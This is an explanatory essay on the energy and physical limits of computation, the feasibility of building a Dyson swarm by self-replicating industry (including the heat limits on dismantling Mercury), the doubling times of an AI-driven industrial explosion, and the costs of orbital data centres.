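Existing devices still use more energy than the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 superconducting circuit that added 8-bit numbers and dissipated 24 kT at each junction, about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature. Such circuits operate only a few degrees above absolute zero, so their total energy use on Earth includes refrigeration.

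Even a perfect reversible computer would sometimes have to erase bits. New memory cells start out in unknown states, and setting N of them to zero takes at least N × kT ln 2 of energy. Errors also build up, because heat or quantum tunnelling occasionally flips a bit. Sandberg and colleagues explain that a computer can correct an error by moving it into a spare bit, but has to erase the spare before reusing it.

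Correcting errors could take very little energy. An energy barrier between a bit's two states keeps it stable, and the chance that heat will flip the bit falls as e^(−B/kT), where B is the barrier's height. Raising B from 20 kT to 40 kT cuts this factor from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If a reversible computer made one error in a billion operations and erased one bit to correct each, the Sun could in principle power 10⁵⁶ operations per second, though the builder would run out of hardware long before reaching that rate.

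### Why published estimates differ

Arbital's figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a star is older than the 10⁴⁷ in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom's earlier paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* attributes 10⁴² to Bradbury, as a rough estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

The figure probably goes back to Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about molecular machinery. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* described a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube that used tiny sliding rods instead of transistors. It would execute 10²¹ instructions per second on about 100,000 watts, or 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. At that efficiency, the Sun's output would support 4 × 10⁴² instructions per second. The planet's mass seems not to have affected the result, since 10²¹ of these computers at three grams each, excluding cooling and power supply, would weigh less than a five-hundredth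 of the main asteroid belt.

Each operation in Bostrom's later figure uses little more energy than the Landauer limit. One of Drexler's instructions uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, enough to erase 35,000 bits at 300 K. An instruction, such as adding two long numbers, involves many bit-level steps, so most of the difference between 10⁴² and 10⁴⁷ seems to come from what is counted as an operation. The two estimates are fairly close on how good a computer could become.

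Dividing the Sun's output by each published rate shows how much energy the estimate allows for one operation.

| Estimate | Hardware assumed | What it counts | Rate per second | Joules for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddison and colleagues | Supercomputer, 2017 | FLOPs | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sharma | AI chips, 2026 | FLOPs | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| Arbital, probably from Drexler's design | Molecular mechanical computer | Instructions | 10⁴² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
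| Scharf and Witkowski | Landauer limit at 290 K | 32-bit FLOPs | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Bostrom (2014) | Molecular machinery near the Landauer limit | Bit operations | 10⁴⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* | Landauer limit at 2.7 K | Bit operations | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²³ |

### The ultimate physical limits

Physics also limits how fast an object can compute, whatever its design. Under the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Bremermann's limit, an older bound, is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter.

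In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass (9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc²) took part in the computation, it would perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, several thousand times what the whole Sun could power at the Landauer limit. But converting all that mass to energy would produce a ball of radiation at about 600 million degrees, which nobody knows how to contain or program. If it could radiate freely, it would shine as brightly as the Sun and use up its energy in less than a billionth of a second.

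The laptop can outdo a Dyson swarm because the Margolus-Levitin limit depends on the energy a computer contains, which it can keep, while Landauer's limit depends on the energy it turns into heat, which it has to replace. The Margolus-Levitin limit hardly matters for buildable machines. A system with only 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the minimum needed to erase one bit at 300 K, could change state 17 trillion times a second, thousands of times faster than the clock of a current processor.

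### How many minds

Writers often convert these rates into a number of minds by dividing by the computation one brain emulation would need. An emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so estimates of the computation required rest on indirect arguments.

*Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives two estimates. Hans Moravec worked out how much computing would replicate part of the retina, whose function researchers already understood, and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. Bostrom used the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire, and got 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Ralph Merkle started from energy instead, as *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes. A nerve signal travels by jumping between gaps in the fibre's insulation, using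 about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump, so 10 watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second in the brain. The same post reports a median of 10¹⁸ across the estimates that the research group AI Impacts collected.

The number of minds the Sun could support is inversely proportional to the computation each one needs. With 16-bit chips of 2026, the Sun could power 6 × 10²⁴ emulations if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 6 × 10²⁰ if each needs 10¹⁸. Arbital multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 100 operations per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second for each brain. It states that a star could support 10²⁵ lives, though its own inputs give 10²⁶. The entry also expresses doubt that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse, and that the human brain uses its computing power efficiently. If synapses need more operations, a star could support fewer emulations, but if the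 brain is inefficient, it could support more minds that don't copy the brain's design.

Bostrom's 10⁴⁷ operations are on single bits, while the brain estimates count larger steps, such as the effect of one signal at one synapse. Dividing 10⁴⁷ by 10¹⁸ gives 10²⁹ minds per star only if each of these steps takes one bit operation. If each takes a thousand, the number of minds falls to 10²⁶, and Bostrom's total for all reachable stars falls by the same factor.

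### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from 6 × 10³⁸ FLOP per second, the result for 16-bit arithmetic on 2026 chips, and shows how much each input could change that figure. Among the inputs with known limits, hardware efficiency could make the largest difference to how much computing the Sun could power. The share of sunlight captured comes next, and depends on what someone can build.

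| Input | Range | Shift, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | Measured | Less than 0.01 |
| Share of sunlight that powers computers | From all of it down to what Mercury's copper allows with today's servers | 0 to −4 |
| Performance in use | From NVIDIA's peak figure down to a tenth of it | 0 to −1 |
| Number format | From 16-bit to 4-bit | +1 in FLOPs, about 0 in bit operations |
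| Hardware efficiency | From 2026 chips to the Landauer limit at 300 K | 0 to +6 |
| Unit | Counting bit operations instead of 16-bit or 32-bit FLOPs | +2.4 to +3, with no extra computing |
| Temperature, for hardware at the Landauer limit | From 300 K to 10 K | 0 to +1.5, for 810,000 times the radiator area |
| Reversible computation | From none to nearly complete | No known maximum; each +1 takes about 100 times the hardware |
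| Operations per emulated brain | From 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ per second | 4 in the number of minds, 0 in the amount of computing |

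## Building the collectors: self-replicating machinery and the limits of growth

Premise 3 is that someone can build the machinery to capture the Sun's output. Ordinary construction would be too slow. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, and a factory that finished one square kilometre of collector every second would need more than a billion years to cover it. Proposals for a complete swarm therefore rely on self-replicating machinery.

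### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of this kind is Armstrong and Sandberg's model of dismantling Mercury. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. The details are in the March 2013 preprint. According to readers who have compared the two versions, the published journal article reduces this part to a single paragraph.

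The model has five inputs.

1. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mines as usable energy.
3. A tenth of that energy throws material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or is lost.
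4. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The first square kilometre of panels receives 9,100 watts per square metre and supplies about 3 billion watts, of which 0.3 billion goes to lifting material off Mercury. Escaping the planet's gravity takes 9 million joules per kilogram, so the mine can launch 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes 680 square kilometres of collectors at the model's 3.9 kilograms per square metre. If everything launched in one five-year round were ready at the start of the next, six rounds would multiply the original area by 10¹⁷, more than enough for the whole sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg's full simulation finishes in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's mass leaving in the last four years.

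The five-year processing time affects this pace far more than energy does, and doubling it would roughly double the length of the project. A square metre of collector requires about 700 million joules under these assumptions and delivers 3,000 watts, so it delivers that much energy in less than three days. The size of the first array also matters much less than the processing time. Starting with half a million square kilometres instead of one square kilometre would save only two rounds, or ten years.

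The model tracks collectors and energy but leaves out the mines, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply just as fast. Removing Mercury in four years means launching 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or 35 kilograms a second from every square metre of its surface. Each square metre would have to launch as much as the entire first mine could.

### The heat objection

Equipment working at that rate would also melt. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but give no surface temperature. We can calculate one from their figures by assuming that all the energy not used for lifting becomes heat at the planet.

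- Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Over four years (1.26 × 10⁸ seconds), that is 1.4 × 10²² watts.
- If lifting takes a tenth of the energy, the other nine tenths come to 1.3 × 10²³ watts of heat.
- Mercury's surface area is 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so each square metre has to radiate 1.7 × 10⁹ watts.
- By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, T = (1.7 × 10⁹ / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4), which is about 13,000 K.

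The surface of the Sun is at about 5,800 K, and iron boils at around 3,100 K. Even large errors in the inputs would make little difference, because temperature depends on the fourth root of the heat. With a hundredth of the heat, the heated surface would still be at over 4,000 K.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the model, makes the same objection, noting that the most heat-resistant material known, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at around 4,000 K. Refrigerators wouldn't help, because their hot sides would melt too. The builders couldn't store the heat inside the planet either. At full solar power, Mercury would warm by more than a degree a second even if the heat spread evenly through it, and in reality heat takes decades to travel a few tens of metres through rock.

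The work therefore has to slow to a rate at which the surface can shed the heat. The next table shows how long the work would take at several surface temperatures. The third column uses the model's ratio of nine parts heat to one part lifting. The last column uses the blog post's more generous assumption that heat and lifting are equal.

| Surface temperature | Heat the surface can radiate (watts) | Years to dismantle Mercury, heat nine times lifting | Years, heat equal to lifting |
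|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 120,000 | 13,000 |
| 2,000 K, around the melting point of rock and iron | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,600 | 840 |
| 3,000 K, close to the boiling point of iron | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,500 | 170 |
| 4,000 K, the limit for any known solid | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 470 | 52 |

These times assume that the planet keeps its full surface until the end. Its surface would shrink, so each time would be about two thirds longer.

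Moving work off the planet would help, because a factory in orbit could radiate its heat from there. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine such a factory turning the launched rock into collectors. The launchers would still be on the ground, however. If they wasted a tenth of their energy, and nothing else on Mercury produced any heat, a four-year removal would bring the surface to about 4,400 K. The blog post suggests throwing rock only a few hundred metres up and catching it with a heavy satellite that skims past the surface, so that the satellite absorbs the heat of the impact. Nobody has worked out how large the satellite would have to be to survive.

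Using less material is more promising. A thin iron film could cover the whole sphere with a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and lifting that much off the planet would take 3 × 10²⁷ joules. With Mercury's surface at 1,000 K, the work would take 200 years at the model's ratio of heat to lifting energy, or 22 years if the two were equal. Struts and power converters would add mass and increase the time in proportion.

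The material for the film could also come from asteroids. The blog post gives the mass of the main belt as 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, about seven times what the film needs. That mass is spread over many small bodies, which have far more surface per tonne than Mercury and hardly any gravity. Escaping from Ceres, the largest, takes about a seventieth of the energy per kilogram that escaping from Mercury does. Sunlight in the belt is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so the miners would need larger collectors or power beamed from closer to the Sun.

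The heat objection rules out the 31-year schedule for the whole planet, but it weakens the argument for abundance much less. Suppose Mercury's surface stays at 1,000 K and the rest of the model is unchanged, including the heavy collectors. The mine could then launch 1.6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms a year, enough for new collectors that deliver 6 × 10²⁰ watts. Each year's production would supply ten billion times the power that data centres use today. Growth would be linear from then on instead of exponential, and completing the sphere would take hundreds of thousands of years.

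### How fast industry could copy itself

The five-year cycle in the Mercury model is an assumption. Economic data on existing factories give another way to estimate how quickly an automated industry could double.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do all the work humans do at a competitive cost (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and no other new technology. Today, building factories faster than the workforce grows has little point, because nobody would be available to run the extra ones. If machines did the work, nearly all output could go into building more machines.

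The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy could sustain. In its simplest form, the balance for each industry is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, A is the table of materials each industry uses up per unit of output, D covers the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment each industry needs. The calculation finds the highest growth rate g at which some mix of industries can meet all these needs at once.

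The growth rate, g, is simple to calculate for a single industry whose machines make only copies of themselves. If materials and repairs take half of each year's output, and producing one machine a year requires 0.7 machines, then g = (1 − 0.5) / 0.7, or 0.71 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 / g, just under a year.

Using the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Making robots ten times as expensive would barely change the result, since they are a small part of what the economy has to produce. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could repay its cost in six weeks, but robots could not double every six weeks, because the mines, steelworks and power stations they depend on have to double too.

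Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates a doubling time of about a year in two other ways. First, American manufacturing each year produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management could shorten that. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would pay for itself in five months, but new robots need new factories, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Saving the cost of human engineers and managers then brings it back down to about one year. These estimates all rely on similar data about how much today's equipment can produce, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

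The first doubling would be slower. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the present American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for rapid growth. Electricity is slow to expand because power stations need so much equipment. With half of output saved and a construction delay of six months, energy production in the model doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

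The same work includes a simpler model in which investors build an automated sector from scratch, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent of national income each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 per cent. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because nearly all the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

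Technology could slow growth or speed it up. Oil is the only raw material Binder expects to run short, after the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that ran on solar and nuclear electricity at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks for ways to speed growth up with existing methods, such as dropping equipment and services needed only by human workers, raising average plants to the standard of the best, and building cheaper machinery that wears out sooner.

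The number of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper with experience, so that one to five doublings of their number would double the growth rate. It uses biology to set an upper limit on how fast they could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that something with a brain and a body can replicate that fast. This is weak evidence about how fast industry could grow, because neither animal makes steel or solar panels.

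The slowest figure comes from a fusion-powered probe that Robert Freitas, an American researcher, described on paper in 1980. The probe, with its 500-tonne replicator, would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel so slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat the design's assumptions as extremely conservative.

### Fifty-three doublings

The Sun emits 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as data centres used in 2025. Since log₂(7 × 10¹⁵) is 52.6, data centre power use would have to double about 53 times to match the Sun's output. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the number of years this would take.

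| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Years to the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Freitas's probe | 26,000 |
| 30 years | Growth of 2.3 per cent a year | 1,600 |
| 6 years | The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 320 |
| 4.4 years | Growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025, 17 per cent | 230 |
| 2 years | Binder, electrified economy | 105 |
| 1 year | Binder; Forethought | 53 |
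| 7 months | Average pace of the Mercury model | 31 |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 6 |

The doubling time affects the result far more than the starting point does. A tenfold error in data centres' power use adds or removes 3.3 doublings. Starting from all human energy use, which is 360 times as large, leaves 44 doublings. The doubling times in the table differ by a factor of more than four thousand, and the total growth times differ by the same factor.

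Growth would be unlikely to stay at one rate for 53 doublings, so no row is a forecast. An economy on Binder's path would start more slowly and, if Forethought is right about experience, speed up later. If doublings took a year at first, and that time halved after every three doublings but never fell below six weeks, the whole expansion would take about ten years. Such a calculation can fail because a physical constraint that is irrelevant for the first thirty or forty doublings may stop the next one, as the heat limit at Mercury shows.

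### How soon growth would use up the Sun

The same arithmetic shows how quickly steady growth would exhaust a vast supply. At 2.3 per cent a year, close to the average since the 1960s, energy use grows about tenfold each century. Humanity would need the Sun's whole output after about 1,350 years. Nachtrieb and Smith express the general rule as

t = ln(L / D₀) / r

where L is the Sun's output, D₀ is present energy use and r is the continuous growth rate. The logarithm comes to 30.6. At 1 per cent a year, the supply lasts about 3,000 years. At their AI-era rate of 15 per cent, it lasts 204.

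The last doubling would use half of the Sun's output. An industry that doubled every year and already used 1 per cent of that output would have less than seven years of growth left. More efficient computers would extend the growth in computing, but not by much. A millionfold improvement, which would take today's chips to about the Landauer limit, would add twenty doublings.

To grow beyond the Sun's output, a civilisation would need other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast it could reach them. If its energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would need the output of the entire galaxy about 1,100 years after it began using all of the Sun's. In that time, light crosses roughly 1 per cent of the galaxy's width.

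Suppose that a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years, it has reached a sphere of radius ct. If stars are spread evenly, the power available to it is proportional to the volume:

P ∝ (4/3) × π × (ct)³

Power can therefore grow no faster than the cube of t, the time since expansion began. Doubling t multiplies the cube by eight, whereas exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals. The growth rate of the cube is 3/t, which falls over time. After a century of expansion at light speed it is 3 per cent a year, and after a thousand years it is 0.3 per cent.

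This limit would take effect early. Nachtrieb and Smith find that a civilisation growing at rate r would have to expand faster than light to sustain that rate once its radius reached 3c/r. For 15 per cent a year, that radius is 20 light-years, and by their estimate of stellar density, the stars within it emit about 130 times as much power as the Sun. The civilisation would reach the limit only 33 years after it began using all of the Sun's output. For an economy that doubled every year, the radius is 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star.

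Real expansion would be slower than this, because spacecraft travel below light speed and need time to build collectors when they arrive. The galaxy is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick near the Sun, so once the sphere is much wider than that, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time instead of the cube. Sending probes directly to distant stars or galaxies, instead of advancing from one star to the next, doesn't avoid the limit, because they can't travel faster than light either.

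If an agent valued every extra unit of energy equally and wanted to keep growing by a fixed percentage each year, even the galaxy's energy would be scarce for it. Its growth would slow from exponential to cubic within decades or centuries of outgrowing its home star.

### Where the growth could stall

The doubling times assume that someone keeps reinvesting. Binder estimates that giving everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. Using the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings of humanity's energy use, so ordinary consumption could drive only a small part of the growth. The rest would need some other motive, such as a wish for computation or a race between rival builders. Nachtrieb and Smith list high electricity prices and more efficient hardware among the forces that could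 slow demand for AI much sooner.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Input-output tables can support premise 3, at least for industry on Earth, but whether anyone would choose such growth is a question for premise 5.

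Economists who doubt explosive growth often point to the tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". Tasks depend on one another, so the slowest to improve hold back total output. In their analysis of past growth, productivity would have grown far more slowly if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding, however fast the machines already in use improved.

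Binder replies that production can still grow a great deal when AI can't do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That answers an objection about the next decade or two on Earth, but twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings. With the same number of workers, an industry that used the Sun's whole output could leave people no more than about one part in twenty trillion of the work. A swarm therefore needs practically complete automation, so it depends much more heavily than Binder's forecast does on his expectation that AI will soon take over the remaining tasks.

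The evidence on doubling times in Binder's tables also comes from factories on Earth, which have air, water, rich ores and suppliers across the planet. Most of the growth would have to happen in space, because waste heat would warm Earth's surface by a degree after about six doublings of humanity's energy use, or about fourteen if only data centres grew. In space, builders would need to replace hundreds of industries with versions that work in a vacuum and use whatever the local rock contains. Parts launched from Earth could fill gaps for the first few doublings. After that, Earth could not supply even a component that made up a millionth of the total mass.

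Computer chips may be the hardest part. Binder finds that the chips needed to automate industry are a small share of its output, but a swarm built for computing would need them in every section. If each GPU and its share of the site used 2,500 watts, the Sun's output could power 1.5 × 10²³ GPUs. Chip factories are among the most complex on Earth, and their supply chain would have to grow as fast as the collectors. If that supply chain took five years to double while everything else took one year, the swarm could have abundant power but few computers to use it.

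Nobody has yet built an industrial system that copies itself from raw materials without human workers. Armstrong and Sandberg give the example of an acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. It proves that self-replication is possible, but an acorn needs soil, water and air, and it can make only an oak. The doubling times in the table above exclude the time required to design and test a replicator for Mercury or an asteroid.

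*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* gives a much more modest estimate. It proposes a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites based around Mars, with construction starting by 2040 and launches every two years when the planets are well placed. Within fifty years, the swarm would generate 18.35 trillion watts, as much as the world used in 2019 but only one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. Capturing the rest would take another 44 years if the swarm then doubled every year, but 10¹⁵ years, far longer than the Sun will shine, if it kept adding the same amount every fifty years.

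## Data centres in orbit: what the first plans show about cost

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that runs computing hardware on solar power. The companies planning the first ones would build every part on Earth and launch it by rocket, so they wouldn't need self-replicating machinery. These projects are tiny next to a Dyson swarm, but analysts can already estimate their cost.

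### Plans and launches up to December 2026

Google announced its research effort, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites, one kilometre in radius, that would carry Google's own AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google planned two test satellites by early 2027, and the first reached orbit on 1 October 2026. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the satellite has four chips and about a kilowatt of solar power, and that heat limits the chips to running for 15 minutes at a time. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test". Google plans to test the links between satellites with two more in 2027.

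SpaceX's plan is far larger. In January 2026 it applied to the FCC for up to one million satellites, at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, and asked the regulator to waive the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC approved part of the application on 25 November and deferred the rest. Under the deadlines it set, reported in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026), SpaceX must start deployment by November 2033, have a tenth of the satellites up by 2035, and half by November 2038.

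In June, shortly before selling shares to the public, SpaceX unveiled the design of AI1, its first data-centre satellite. It is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives its power as 150 kilowatts and calls the economics unproven. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA announced the computing platform that satellites in SpaceX's Starmind constellation will use.

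Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects much faster progress than the FCC's deadlines require. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) quotes his February 2026 prediction that within five years SpaceX would be launching "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space". Each year's launches would add several times the power of all the world's data centres (a gigawatt is a billion watts).

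### What continuous sunlight costs

The main attraction of orbit is cheap, steady electricity. A satellite orbiting above the line between day and night can stay in sunlight about 95 per cent of the time. A solar farm on the ground averages 28 to 32 per cent of its rated power because of night and weather. A data centre that runs on it around the clock therefore needs batteries or a gas turbine as well.

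In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) compare the cost of supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years. Their calculation for orbit has four steps.

1. Cheap silicon panels lose about 8 per cent of their output each year in orbit, mostly to radiation. After five years, 0.92⁵, or 66 per cent, remains.
2. Guaranteeing one kilowatt at the end therefore takes 1 / (0.66 × 0.95), or 1.6 kilowatts of panels at the start.
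3. Panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites produce 91 watts per kilogram, so these weigh 17.6 kilograms.
4. The panels cost about $1,200, and launching them costs 17.6 times the launch price per kilogram.

On the ground, solar panels with twelve hours of batteries and a gas turbine cost $5,590 per continuous kilowatt. Orbital power costs $1,200 per kilowatt plus the price of launching 17.6 kilograms, so it would match the ground system at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. A ground system with no gas backup needs so many batteries that it costs $20,300 per kilowatt, which orbit could match at almost $1,100 per kilogram. With lighter panels that produce 189 watts per kilogram, the most that Parrack and Moorhouse consider feasible, orbit would match the gas-backed system at about $570 per kilogram.

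Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. Whether the price falls far enough depends on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, and on how many times each of its two stages can fly. The next table combines Parrack and Moorhouse's launch estimates with the formula above.

| Launch vehicle | Launch cost per kilogram | Panels and launch, per continuous kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rockets | $1,500 | $27,500 |
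| Starship, used once | $475 | $9,500 |
| Starship, booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | $228 | $5,200 |
| Starship, both stages fly 10 times | $93 | $2,800 |
| Starship, both stages fly 25 times | $51 | $2,100 |

Parrack and Moorhouse find that orbital solar power would be cheaper than any current source on Earth if launch cost around $50 per kilogram. A cost of $2,100 per kilowatt, divided by the 43,800 kilowatt-hours that one kilowatt of continuous power supplies in five years, comes to just under five cents per kilowatt-hour. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had reused one booster, but it had not yet recovered an upper stage to fly again. The estimates also reflect SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge other companies more because it has no close rival.

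The $250 threshold favours orbit because it assigns the whole price of the ground system to five years of electricity, although panels on the ground last for decades. If the owner spread that price over twenty years at 7 per cent interest, the five-year cost would fall to about $2,200 and the threshold to about $55 per kilogram, not counting replacement batteries. A comparison of complete data centres, with the cost of ground buildings and equipment spread over twenty years, is a better guide.

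### Radiators, dead chips and slow links

A common objection to data centres in orbit is that a satellite can shed its heat only by radiating it. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse think thin carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram if they ran at 20 °C, some sixty degrees warmer than the station's coolant. A white panel at that temperature emits 770 watts per square metre from its two faces and absorbs 137 from the Sun and the Earth, which leaves 633. The panel weighs 3.6 kilograms per square metre with its pipes and pumps, so it sheds about 175 watts per kilogram.

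Their formula assumes that white paint reflects the Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the net figure should be about 8 per cent lower. This hardly affects the conclusion, because a kilowatt of computing needs only about 1.6 square metres of radiator, compared with 8 square metres of solar panels. In the most cautious of their three orbital scenarios, radiators make up 13 per cent of the satellite's mass and 4.5 per cent of the total cost.

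But nobody has flown radiators like these yet. Beals told reporters that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's test satellite. The consultancy BCG ranks cooling and in-orbit maintenance as the main bottlenecks and considers launch much closer to ready, which is roughly the reverse of Parrack and Moorhouse's ranking. The satellite's design also matters. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* thought cheap cooling was plausible for separate satellites, but calculated that a single large station would need coolant pipes about a metre wide.

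Maintenance is harder to solve. A technician on the ground can replace a failed chip and keep the rack around it working, but a chip that fails in orbit is not replaced, and its share of the panels, radiators and launch cost is wasted. Using failure rates from a 16,384-GPU cluster run by Meta, Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9 per cent of chips fail each year. After five years, 62 per cent (0.91⁵) still work, so they add 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips. They exclude the chips because a ground operator would have to buy the same replacements.

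Capacity over the five years averages about 80 per cent of the original, so an operator who cares only about total output needs 25 per cent more hardware. One who needs full capacity on the last day has to launch 60 per cent more at the start. Some of the cost might be avoidable, because the panels and chips lose capacity at nearly the same rate. An array just large enough on the first day would still power all the surviving chips on the last, so it wouldn't need to be oversized as in step 2 above.

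The real failure rate in orbit could also be higher than 9 per cent. Radiation adds to the risk, though early tests are encouraging. One of Google's chips survived about twenty times the dose expected in five years at 550 kilometres without permanent failure. But its memory began to show irregularities at less than three times the expected five-year dose.

The links between satellites limit what work the satellites can do. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, which is far too little for this. Google's satellites would fly close together to allow faster links, and the company has reached 1,600 gigabits per second between one pair of devices on a laboratory bench. Even with fast enough links, a cluster of 81 satellites, each with AI1's power, would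 draw only 12 megawatts, about an eighth of the power of the NVIDIA site used earlier as an example.

Other designs bring the chips closer together. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long satellite whose neighbouring units, half a metre apart, exchange 800 gigabits per second over copper. Starcloud, which launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one NVIDIA H100 in 2025, wants to dock 40-megawatt modules to a central spine, which would require assembly in space on a scale nobody has attempted. Answering users' questions is easier because each request is independent. Parrack and Moorhouse expect the first orbital data centres to mainly do this work.

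### The cost of a whole data centre

Parrack and Moorhouse also estimate the full cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. Their two cheaper orbital cases assume lighter servers and cheaper launch.

| Scenario | Servers and chips ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 25.6 | 12.0 | 37.6 |
| Earth, off-grid, solar and batteries | 25.6 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
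| Earth, off-grid, solar and gas | 25.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 25.6 | 22.6 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 25.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 25.6 | 4.7 | 30.3 |

Data centres in orbit would cost about the same as those on Earth if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. Servers account for more than half the cost both in orbit and on Earth, which limits how much cheap sunlight can save. The best orbital case is 18 per cent cheaper than the best case on Earth, and the $100 case is only 5 per cent cheaper. If radiators were as heavy as those on the International Space Station, they would add $3.5 billion to the $100 case and make it more expensive than a data centre on the grid.

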